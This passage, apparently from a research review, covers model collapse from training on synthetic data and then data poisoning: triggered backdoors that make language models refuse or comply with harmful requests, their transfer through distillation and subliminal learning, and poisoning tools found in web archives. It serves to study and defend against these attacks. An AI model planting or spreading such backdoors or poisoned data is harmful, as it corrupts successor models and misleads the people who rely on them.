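| Average error that grows without limit | Proofs by Shumailov and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues | A few extreme runs can dominate the average |
| Amplified flaws | Cross-hatched faces; saturated colours | The flaws depend on the model |
| Worse results on real data | OPT-125m's perplexity; BLIP-2's BLEU-4 score | Few generations; OPT-125m still learned part of the task |

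Suresh and colleagues count a model as collapsed when one of its parameters tends to zero or is confined to a small set of values. Alemohammad and colleagues call a loop MAD if the expected distance between the model's output and the real data grows with each generation. A bell curve whose centre drifts away from the real data while its width stays the same would be MAD without losing any variety.

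Xu and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of a loop that estimated the variance of a bell curve from 100 samples per generation. The true variance was 1. After 500 generations, the estimate had fallen below 0.05 in more than 70% of the runs, but in one run it had risen above 10,000. That run accounts for most of the average squared error, which was more than 12,000. The large average could therefore be mistaken for a sign that the models had become far too varied, although most had lost nearly all their variety.

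Xu and colleagues prefer a definition based on a single run, since developers of large models can't repeat the whole process thousands of times. In their definition, a model collapses if, after enough generations, it almost certainly differs from the truth by at least some fixed amount, however large the original sample was. This covers models that become too wide as well as those that become too narrow. But it describes what happens after infinitely many generations, so it is of little use for judging the next two or three versions of a commercial model.

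*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting broadly, as any change in a model's predictions after training on its own output. This makes decline inevitable by definition, but doesn't distinguish a trivial change from one that ruins the model.

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes loops whose error grows without limit from loops whose error levels off. The second kind avoids collapse in the sense of unlimited error but still produces a worse model than the first generation's. The distinction matters because mixing in real data can slow or stop the decline. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) points out that many early studies instead assumed that each generation's output replaces all earlier data.

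## When synthetic data does harm and when it does not

A developer who scrapes the web again gets the old human text along with whatever models have added since. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared two versions of the loop. In one, each generation's output replaces all earlier data, as in most of the experiments so far. In the other, the output joins the earlier data, so the original real data stays in the training set.

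### Replacing old data or keeping it

The comparison is easiest to follow in linear regression, where the researchers could calculate the error exactly. Each sample has d input numbers and a label, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the d weights from T real samples, then produces new noisy labels for the same inputs. The next model learns from those labels. The error is the average squared gap between a model's predictions and the true weighted sum.

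If each generation trains only on the latest labels, the error of generation n is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

If it trains on all the labels so far, the error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The labels added in generation i make up 1/i of the training set at that point, so their noise has a weight of 1/i in the estimate and 1/i² in the squared error. The 1/i² weights never add up to more than π²/6, about 1.645, however long the loop runs.

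Suppose there are 100 weights, a noise variance of 1 and 1,101 samples per generation, so the first factor is 0.1. The middle column below is a control that Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out. In it, each generation trains only on the latest model's output, but the amount of output grows to match the accumulated data.

| Generation | Latest output only | Latest output only, growing amount | All data kept |
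|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 |

More data alone slows the decline but does not stop it, since the middle column keeps rising with the logarithm of n. Keeping the old data stops the decline, even though only 1% of the training set is real by generation 100.

But "avoiding collapse" here means only that the error stays below a fixed limit. With 100 times as much real data, the error would have fallen to about 0.0009. The synthetic data brought none of that improvement, and a developer who had simply kept the first model would have an error of 0.10.

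The factor of π²/6 may hold well beyond linear regression, as *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues. The paper also cites an older statistical result that an estimate from one round of synthetic data usually has twice the variance of an estimate from real data, which agrees with the first formula for n = 2.

### The same test on text, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data is synthetic. The table gives the loss on held-out stories, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens when generating text. At 1.0 the model samples from its own probabilities, and lower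 values make unlikely tokens rarer.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, all data kept | Generation 4, latest output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 9 million parameters, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2 design, about 125 million parameters, temperature 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Running the loop at low temperature did far more damage than running it at normal temperature, as expected if errors that are always in the same direction add up fastest. Keeping the old data protected the model almost as well at low temperature. The growing all-synthetic dataset gave a loss of 2.18 for the smallest model, so the amount of data again explains only part of the difference.

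A diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules gave similar results over eight generations. When new data replaced the old, most of the harm came in the first synthetic generation. When the data accumulated, the loss stayed roughly constant.

The image experiment is less reassuring. The researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, on photographs of celebrities. With replacement, it ended up drawing essentially one face. With accumulation, the error still rose in each generation, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses became rare in the generated faces. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them, so it had not lost the ability to represent them.

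The results for the StyleGAN2 faces are also disputed. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real pictures only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same curves and saw the error level off at a fairly low value. They also report that quality fell quickly despite accumulation in an experiment on a much smaller set of pictures, and they don't know why. Accumulation seems to help everywhere, but the claim that it prevents collapse is better supported for language models than for images.

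In practice, developers can't train on all the accumulated data, because computation costs money. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, therefore tested a third arrangement, in which real and synthetic data accumulate but each generation trains on a sample of fixed size. They found that performance got worse gradually, without the explosive decline that replacement can cause.

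A simulation with a very simple language model gave results consistent with this. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained each generation on only ten samples. When these were drawn at random from the real data and all earlier models, the drift from the first model soon levelled off, and only one of 100 runs shrank to a single token within 500 generations. When the samples came only from the few most recent models, every kind of variety eventually disappeared. Old data evidently has to remain available, even if each model is trained on only a little of it.

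### One synthetic sample in a thousand

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They report that a synthetic share as small as one in a thousand can cause collapse. (The abstract of the October 2024 version gave the figure as 1%.)

They also use linear regression, but they train only once, on a mixture. The real labels follow the true weights, and the synthetic labels follow slightly different ones. Let p be the synthetic share of the n samples and c² the average squared gap between the two kinds of label, leaving noise aside. When n is much larger than d, the error is approximately

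σ²d/n + p²c²

Collecting more data shrinks the first term but not the second. With unlimited data, the model's weights settle a fraction p of the way from the true weights to the synthetic ones. The error can't fall below this floor, which the researchers call "strong collapse", unless the synthetic share goes to zero. They define synthetic data as any data that differs systematically from the real data, whether or not a model produced it.

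The floor can be extremely low. The values below follow from the formula if σ² and c² are both 1. The last column is the amount of data at which the floor equals the ordinary error.

| Synthetic share | Floor | Samples per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 |

With 0.1% synthetic data, a developer would need about a million samples per weight before noticing any effect. Even the larger Apertus model was trained on just over 200 tokens per parameter. A neural network's parameter is not the same as a weight in this formula, but the gap is so large that the 0.1% figure probably has little bearing on current models. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, repeats the figure as a share that can halt a model's progress, but this is true only in the limit of infinite data.

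The experiments with language models fit this more cautious reading. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters on children's stories, then mixed stories it generated into the training data of new models, in shares from 0.1% to 100%. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expect progress to plateau eventually, or at least become much slower, but they did not observe a plateau.

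The model's formula also implies that the same synthetic data can help a developer who has little real data and harm one who has plenty. With 100 weights, a noise variance of 1 and c² = 0.1 for the synthetic labels, adding 1,000 synthetic samples to 1,000 real ones lowers the error from about 0.10 to about 0.075. Adding 10,000 synthetic samples to 10,000 real ones raises the error from 0.01 to 0.03.

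Dohmatob and colleagues disagree with Gerstgrasser and colleagues mostly about what counts as collapse. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' linear model with all data kept, the error levels off at about 0.164 and never falls, however much data accumulates. They say this avoids collapse because the error is bounded, while Dohmatob and colleagues would call it collapse because more data no longer helps.

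Making a model larger can increase or reduce the harm from synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues varied model size by training on m random combinations of the inputs, which roughly approximates a neural network of width m. When the synthetic labels were poor, larger models generally suffered more. This trend can reverse once m exceeds the number of samples, although even very large models still suffer some harm. With good synthetic labels and plenty of real ones, the largest models did best.

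In a test with GPT-2 models trained only on synthetic stories, the models with more layers had lower loss when trained on less than about 10 billion tokens, but the smaller models had lower loss above 30 billion.

### How much is guaranteed to be safe

Seddik and colleagues tried to calculate a safe amount of synthetic data. Their language model only counts which token follows a given context. Every generation trains on the same N real samples plus n samples from the previous model. They measure drift as the total difference in token probabilities between the latest model and the first one.

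Seddik and colleagues prove that the expected drift stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of generations. However, the amount of synthetic data their formula allows grows only with the logarithm of the amount of real data. For a vocabulary of 65 characters and a million real samples, the formula guarantees a drift below 0.1 with at most eight synthetic samples. They conclude that synthetic data should be exponentially scarcer than real data.

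This conclusion is too pessimistic even for their own model. With α = n/(N + n) as the synthetic share, a direct calculation shows that the expected sum of squared differences never exceeds

α²/(n · (1 − α²))

For a million real and a million synthetic samples, this keeps the expected drift below 0.005, so the model would hardly drift even though half of its data were synthetic. The logarithmic formula gives an amount of synthetic data that is certainly safe, but harm may not begin until the amount is vastly larger. In a small test on Shakespeare's text, a neural language model trained only on synthetic text drifted further with each generation, but mixing in real text kept it stable.

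The two theories also make different assumptions about the synthetic data. In the counting model, synthetic samples are right on average and err only by chance, so the real data can keep correcting the model. In the regression model of Dohmatob and colleagues, every synthetic label is wrong in the same way, so more labels can't average the error out. Real generators have both kinds of error, and neither theory gives a percentage that a developer could apply directly.

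### Checking samples before training on them

If consistent errors do most of the harm, it should help to remove bad samples before training. Suppose a generator's answers are correct with probability q, and a checker accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. Among the accepted answers, the correct share is

qa/(qa + (1 − q)b)

If q is 0.6, a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the correct share rises from 60% to 87%, even though the checker accepts one wrong answer in five. The checker discards 38% of the samples.

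Experiments support the idea that a checker need not be perfect. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2025) tested two tasks on which models did worse after training on generated data. One was computing the eigenvalues of a matrix, which describe how it stretches space, and the other was summarising news. Imperfect checkers prevented the collapse in both.

In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of how much checking a model needs to keep improving. They based it on boosting, a classic method that combines many rules, each only slightly better than chance, into an accurate one by concentrating on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. In their experiments, focusing labelling on the hardest examples also improved results.

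A checker needs information that the generator lacks, or it will accept the generator's mistakes. Checking is easy for eigenvalues, because a program can verify the answer by multiplication, but harder for essays. Selection can also reduce variety, as the preference for typical faces did.

Giving synthetic samples less weight is simpler, but Dohmatob and colleagues argue that it can't generally prevent strong collapse. In their formula, a smaller weight acts like a smaller share of synthetic data, so it lowers the floor without removing it. It may still be worth doing, since the floor drops by a factor of about 80 if 10% of the data is synthetic and each synthetic sample counts a tenth as much as a real one.

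Dohmatob and colleagues also tested a more elaborate remedy, in which the model relabels the synthetic samples after each round and trains again. When half the data was real, five rounds restored the normal benefit of more data, but the model did worse than one trained on the real half alone. Both this method and weighting require the developer to know which samples are synthetic, which is often unclear for text from the web.

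### Rephrased pages and invented textbooks

Many developers now add synthetic text to their training data on purpose. The most extensive test of this is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), who trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They trained each model once, so the study covers a single generation and can't show whether damage would build up over several.

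They compared two kinds of synthetic text, both written by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For rephrased text, the model rewrote a web page either in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. For textbook-style text, it wrote new chapters from only keywords or an outline. The researchers mixed each kind with unfiltered web text and measured the loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text.

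Models with 1 billion parameters gave these results:

| Synthetic share | Rephrased text | Textbook-style text |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | better than web text alone | better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens |
| 67% | about as good as 33% | worse than web text alone |
| 100% | no clear advantage over web text | notably worse than web text alone |

With larger amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. A more capable generator did not necessarily help, since text from models with about 8 billion parameters was as good as text from larger ones.

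Rephrased text probably does well because it keeps much of the original page, including names and facts the generator would never have produced on its own. A textbook written from keywords can contain only what the generator has already learned, in the proportions it tends to produce. Kang and colleagues found that words common in the test texts but rare in the training data raised the loss, and that web text covered the widest range of words. This resembles the way rare content disappeared early in the loop experiments. But coverage doesn't fully explain the results, because web text also came closest to the test texts in its word frequencies and still did worse than the best data mixtures.

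Part of the benefit may come from the weak baseline, unfiltered web text. Such text contains a lot of junk, and the researchers liken rewriting in an encyclopedic style to aggressive filtering. A developer who already has well-filtered text might gain less. The baseline also limits what the study can show about strong collapse. That theory assumes that the real data matches the test data exactly, but raw web pages differ from encyclopedia articles in many ways, so synthetic text can be closer to the test data than real text is.

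Larger models tolerated synthetic text less well. When the training data was fixed at 50 billion tokens, the advantage of using one-third synthetic textbooks shrank as the models grew. With rephrased text, a 67% share became slightly worse than a 33% share, and the fitted curves suggest that large models trained only on rephrased text would fall behind those trained on web text. The researchers extended these curves to models of 400 billion parameters, more than 100 times the largest one they trained, so the forecasts are much less certain than the measurements.

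Kang and colleagues describe their evidence on model collapse as mixed. They saw no decline from rephrased text at any scale they consider foreseeable, but the mixtures with textbooks followed the pattern the theory predicts. They also mention Phi-4, part of a series of language models that relied heavily on textbook-style data. Its developers argued that such data particularly improves reasoning, but acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of made-up facts.

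Some methods fall between the two kinds. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a system that turns ordinary training documents into mathematical problems. The text is new, but its subject matter comes from a large and varied collection of real documents.

### What share does measurable harm

The table compares the main results. Each share is a fraction of all the data in one training run, except for OPT-125m, where it is a fraction of the fine-tuning set.

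| Setting | Synthetic share | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with rephrased web text | 33% to 67% | faster learning |
| Pretraining with textbook-style text | 33% | slight benefit once there is enough data |
| Pretraining with textbook-style text | 67% | higher loss |
| GPT-2 on stories, one round | moderate shares | slower improvement with more data |
| Small GPT-2 on stories, generation 4, all data kept | 75% | loss down from 1.82 to 1.74 |
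| Small GPT-2 on stories, generation 4, latest output only | 100% | loss up from 1.82 to 2.39 |
| OPT-125m, repeated fine-tuning | 90% | small decline |
| OPT-125m, repeated fine-tuning | 100% | perplexity up by 20 to 28 points |

In the pretraining study, textbook-style text began to do harm at some point between 33% and 67% of the training data, while rephrased text did no harm even at 67%. The stories written by GPT-2 slowed learning at lower shares, perhaps because GPT-2 had learned from the same small collection and its stories added nothing new. No experiment in the table found noticeable damage to a language model when synthetic data made up 0.1% or 1% of its training data.

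The results also depend on what the synthetic text is compared with. Kang and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so each synthetic token replaced a token from the web. A developer who has run out of good text instead chooses between adding synthetic text and repeating the real text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues report results for both options, using a small GPT-2 model trained on a fifth of TinyStories. One pass over the real stories gave a loss of 2.56. Adding three generations of synthetic stories, each as large as the real set, lowered the loss to 2.28, but going over the real stories three times lowered it to 1.99.

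## Whether poison passes from one model to the next

Developers who train on another model's output often know little about how that model was trained. If an attacker poisoned that model, its output could poison the next one with no further effort from the attacker.

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how much poison ends up in such text. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on sets of 4,000 or 5,000 samples, 2% of them poisoned. Some of the poison concerned an ordinary subject. For example, it gave 3.1415926 as the value of the mathematical constant e (about 2.718) or named OpenAI as the best technology company. The rest installed backdoors that made the model refuse requests, answer negatively or comply with harmful requests.

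The researchers then had the poisoned models answer prompts from public training sets and measured the share of answers that contained poisoned content. They say it stayed below 0.1%, but their detailed results include higher values.

| Poison (2% of training samples) | Success in the poisoned model | Share of generated answers with poisoned content |
|---|---|---|
| False value of e, as plain text | 84% | 1.10% |
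| False value of e, as questions and answers | 100% | 0.22% |
| OpenAI as the best company, as questions and answers | 5% | 0.06% |
| Refusal after a trigger, five methods | 54% to 100% | 0% to 0.40% |
| Negative answers after a trigger, five methods | 25% to 100% | 0% to 0.45% |
| Harmful compliance after a trigger, five methods | 85% to 90% | 0% to 0.12% |

We can learn little about transmission from the result for OpenAI, because the attack barely worked in the first model. In most of the other cases the attack worked very well, but few prompts touched on the poisoned subject. Liang and colleagues searched more than 4.3 million prompts in three public collections, and at most 0.24% of the prompts in any test were about it. The 1.10% for the false value of e is well above that, so the model probably also gave the value to people who hadn't asked about it.

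Even a small share of false samples can be a large number, since 0.22% of a million generated answers is 2,200. To pass on a backdoor, however, the poisoned samples must also contain the trigger, because a refusal after an ordinary prompt can't teach the next model to refuse when the trigger appears.

Liang and colleagues also showed that an attacker can design poison to spread through synthetic data.

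### Whether the poison grows or fades

A simple illustration shows what could happen over several generations. Suppose that a share p of a model's training text is poisoned, and a share q of its output. If each new model trains only on the output of the previous one and the ratio q/p stays the same, the poisoned share after k generations is

p · (q/p)ᵏ

The poison dies out if the ratio of q to p is below one and grows if it is above one. For the false value of e, p is 2% and q is 1.10% or 0.22%, so the ratio is 0.55 or 0.11. After three generations, a set of a million samples would contain about 3,300 poisoned ones if the ratio is 0.55 and about 27 if it is 0.11.

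The ratio probably won't stay the same, because q depends mostly on the prompts. If s is the share of prompts that touch on the subject and a is the probability that the model answers them with the poison, then q is roughly s · a. Suppose s is 0.2% and a is close to 1. A model with 2% poison in its training text then produces output with 0.2% poison, and the ratio is 0.1. But if 0.2% is enough to make the next model give the poisoned answers too, its output also contains 0.2%, and the ratio rises to 1. The poison then persists at a low level, and disappears only if there is too little of it to change the next model's answers.

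Liang and colleagues argue that more poison in the first model, even 40%, would never put more poison into the synthetic text, because the attacker doesn't control the prompts. That follows from the formula if the poison affects only its own subject, but large doses may affect other subjects too. Alber and colleagues' medical models gave more harmful answers even about terms that nobody had attacked, and training on narrow bad examples can change a model's behaviour broadly.

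### Why "dog" should pass on more easily than a trigger

Suppose a poisoned image generator draws cats when asked for dogs, and a developer uses it to make training pictures. Every prompt that mentions a dog then produces a new mislabelled sample, and such prompts are common. But a backdoor that needs a made-up trigger would appear in hardly any of the generated data, because people almost never type the trigger.

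The poisoned share of the data about dogs could grow from one model to the next. Shan and colleagues' 100 optimised samples made up about half of the dog pictures in an update, and SDXL then failed on the poisoned concept 85% of the time. If the next model learned about dogs only from SDXL's pictures, about 85% of those pictures would be wrong, roughly 1.7 times the poisoned share in SDXL's update.

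This overstates the danger somewhat, because not every failed picture of a dog shows a cat. The new pictures would also be ordinary mislabelled ones, and it took 500 to 1,000 of those to poison existing models. About 0.1% of captions in LAION-Aesthetic mention dogs, so a developer whose prompts mentioned dogs as often would have to generate about 600,000 pictures to get 500 wrong pictures of dogs.

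An imploded image generator might pass on more damage than it received. When Ding and colleagues poisoned 100 concepts, 8% of the fine-tuning set was poison, but about 35% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 didn't match their prompts. With 500 concepts, the figures were 40% and 64%. About 10% of the unpoisoned model's pictures don't match their prompts either, but that explains only part of the difference. A successor trained on the damaged model's pictures and their prompts would therefore get a larger share of bad pairs. It might not learn the specific replacements, though, because it can't learn from an unrecognisable picture that "apple" means a hat. Ding and colleagues didn't train a successor, so their work doesn't test these predictions.

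### Triggers in distilled models

Most evidence on how triggers pass between models comes from distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to refuse any request containing the string "tq". They trained a smaller student from the same family on each teacher's answers to 3,000 prompts.

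If none of these prompts contained the trigger, the students did not learn the backdoor. Their refusal rate for "tq" differed from the average rate for six other two-letter strings by at most 0.4 percentage points. The researchers also varied the number of prompts that ended with "tq" for the Qwen student. The difference was 0.8 points with 60 such prompts (2% of the set) and 51 points with 150 (5%). The set was always the same size, so this test can't show whether the number or the share of these prompts matters.

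A student with the backdoor may not have learned it from the teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers and adding the refusal wherever the trigger appeared. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from these 150 refusals as from the teacher, but the Qwen student did not. Its teacher's ordinary answers made the backdoor easier to learn, perhaps because text from a related model is easier for a student to imitate.

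Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared how well a backdoor and a broader change pass from teacher to student. They fine-tuned some teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and others to refuse after a trigger. They then trained students on the teachers' answers to general prompts unrelated to GPQA or the trigger. GPQA scores rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points among students of the first group, but refusals after the trigger rose by only 0.4 points among students of the second, whose teachers refused at least 99% of the time.

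In a control, one of the students showed no gain when it trained on the same kind of answers from a teacher that had never trained on the test questions. The gains are still uncertain because the version of GPQA used for testing has only 198 questions, so five points is about ten questions.

The backdoor did pass to students that learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only from its text. Triggered refusals then rose by 57 points on average, although the students had seen no examples of the backdoor. The trigger in this test consisted of common words, which probably helped the backdoor spread. Web text doesn't contain these probabilities, so this route matters mainly to developers who have access to the teacher.

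These results support the idea that a broad change passes through ordinary text more easily than a rare trigger does. They test the prediction about "dog" only indirectly, because they involve knowledge of science questions rather than a false meaning for a common word. A direct test would be to put both kinds of poison into one model, train a successor on its output and check which one the successor learned.

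### Preferences hidden in numbers

A model can pass some traits to another model through data that never mentions them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and others, 2025) reported this, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything other than numbers. The student, which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on the remaining answers without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than before.

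The preference passes to the next model even though q is zero here by any count of poisoned content. The illustration above therefore underestimates what a model can inherit.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference did not acquire it. They also report that Cloud and others greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano by shuffling the numbers across all the teacher's answers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the data also destroys the signal. In the original experiments, transfer between different models mostly failed, so the numbers do not seem to contain a message that any model could learn.

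Cloud and others proved a theorem that helps to explain why the starting point matters. A simplified version goes as follows. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its preference. Let J describe how the model's output on the number prompts changes with its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

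η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

Δ · (η · JᵀJΔ) = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore can't move in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's change came from a small training step that made "cat" a more likely answer, the student's step can't make it less likely. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, and the result would no longer follow.

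The theorem covers only a small step, and it allows an overlap of zero. It may also explain why triggers are hard to pass on. A backdoored teacher behaves almost normally when the trigger is absent, so JΔ is close to zero for most prompts and the student has little to learn from. However, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors can pass subliminally too.

### How much the starting point matters

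Tang and colleagues tested the requirement directly with small language models whose developers had released several versions. They gave the teacher a preference for an animal and had it write number sequences. They then counted the students that were more likely to name the animal than every control student was.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
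|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but the effect is far weaker. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Transfer was more reliable when the students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

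In some models, much of the signal is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in another model's sequences with random ones that had the same frequencies as the biased teacher's. In Pythia, these sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect, but in OLMo they kept only 5% to 36%. The shuffling test in GPT-4.1 nano gave a different result, so models may carry the signal in different ways.

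Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. The effect can also depend on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt it had seen in training, but in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

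*Subliminal Steering* (2026) finds that the strength of transfer also varies between models and runs, and that current methods don't pass on precise harmful behaviours strongly and consistently. A liking for cats is a much simpler trait than those most poison is meant to instil. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that earlier studies looked only at language models, so their results may not apply to image generators.

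*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that early in training a student model picks up both the teacher's trait and similar ones, and that the effect becomes more specific as training continues.

### Ten generations of owls

Subliminal traits can fade slowly. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had them write number sequences. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these numbers, had that copy write new sequences, and repeated this for ten generations.

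The teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and to 21.1% in the tenth. From the second generation on, each rate averaged about 90% of the one before. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

These numbers come from only three chains, and the researchers chose two of the teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter for numbers. In another chain, the teacher mostly wrote words, so the filter left very little training data and the preference did not pass on. The experiment therefore shows that a trait can last for ten generations, but not how often it would. The researchers also started each generation from the same model and used no other data, which makes transmission more likely.

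A test of behaviour alone can miss a trait that a model has inherited. When the researchers removed the system prompt, none of the tenth-generation models mentioned owls. But on all 20 test prompts, their activations still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. When the researchers added the average shift from one of these models to the original model's activations, the original model began to mention owls even without the system prompt.

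Vo and colleagues also describe *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), a study in which the training text openly showed the trait. Across seven traits, repeated fine-tuning mostly weakened the trait or left it unchanged. In the few runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

### When malicious users choose the training data

An attacker who can influence every generation of a model has an advantage over one who poisons only the first. Some image services show users several pictures and train the next model on the ones they choose. If users choose honestly and the developer trains only on their choices, the output gradually shifts towards what users like best. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies what happens when some users choose maliciously.

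Let φ be the share of malicious users, w(x) the strength of honest users' preference for a picture x, and v(x) that of the malicious users. W and V are the averages of these preferences over the model's current output. If users choose from a very large number of pictures, the share of x in the output changes in each generation by the factor

(1 − φ) · w(x)/W + φ · v(x)/V

This factor plays the same role as q/p. Suppose honest users prefer correct pictures to wrong ones by 3 to 1, and malicious users have the opposite preference. While wrong pictures are rare, W is about 3 and V about 1, so the factor for wrong pictures is (1 − φ)/3 + 3φ. It reaches 1 when 25% of users are malicious. With 20% malicious users, the factor is 0.87 and the wrong pictures die out. With 40%, it is 1.4 and they spread until they make up 30% of the output.

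Wei and Zhang prove more generally that if the two groups' preferences are positively correlated over the current output, honest users' average satisfaction, as the model measures it, can't fall from one generation to the next. This guarantee doesn't hold if the correlation is negative, but the attack may still fail. In the example, the preferences are directly opposed, yet 20% malicious users are too few to keep the wrong pictures in circulation.

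Real data may also protect less well here than it does against ordinary model collapse. When the developer mixes real data into every generation, Wei and Zhang can guarantee only a minimum level of satisfaction, which is lower than the level for the real data when preferences are negatively correlated. They conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence, but their proof doesn't establish how often satisfaction would fall to that minimum.

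## Exposure, filtering and repair

The attacks described so far were experiments in which researchers put the poison directly into the training data. On the open web, someone has to publish the poison, a crawler has to collect it, and it has to get through the developer's filters before a model can learn from it. A team from ETH Zurich, Google, Nvidia and Robust Intelligence demonstrated two practical attacks on web-scale datasets, and IEEE Spectrum reported at the time that the team had found no evidence that anyone had carried them out. Since then, people have released several tools for poisoning AI training data, and some of the tools' output has reached public web archives.

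### What people have published

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as an app so that artists could deter developers from training on their pictures without permission. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days, which shows strong interest but is a poor measure of exposure. The researchers don't report how many altered pictures people posted, how many of those developers collected, or any damage to a commercial model.

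If each download led to one altered picture and a developer collected them all, they would make up 0.04% of a dataset the size of LAION-Aesthetic. The harm would depend on what the pictures had in common. A hundred pictures reinforce one another if they all turn "dog" into "cat", but probably do very little if each attacks a different word.

Poison Fountain, a similar project aimed mainly at text and code, became known in January 2026. It tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect false training data, according to a Register report relayed by Futurism. Its members supposedly work for major US AI companies, but this claim comes from The Register's source.

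The best evidence on what such tools have achieved comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and looked for actions against AI that people discussed or said they had taken. In communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 55.8% of the actions targeted crawlers or training data, mostly by altering pictures to protect them. Only 4.6% of all actions involved data poisoning.

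The researchers then looked for output from Poison Fountain and two crawler tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. They searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data, for pages from three addresses disclosed on Reddit, and found 564 distinct documents. In FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, they found only one page, from a tarpit called Nepenthes.

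These numbers are minimums, since other addresses may exist. Even so, 564 documents are very few in an archive that grows by about 2 billion pages a month. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a trigger, but all 250 taught the model the same response to the same phrase. Pages with assorted errors don't teach a single response, so their effects should mostly not accumulate.

### From the web to a model

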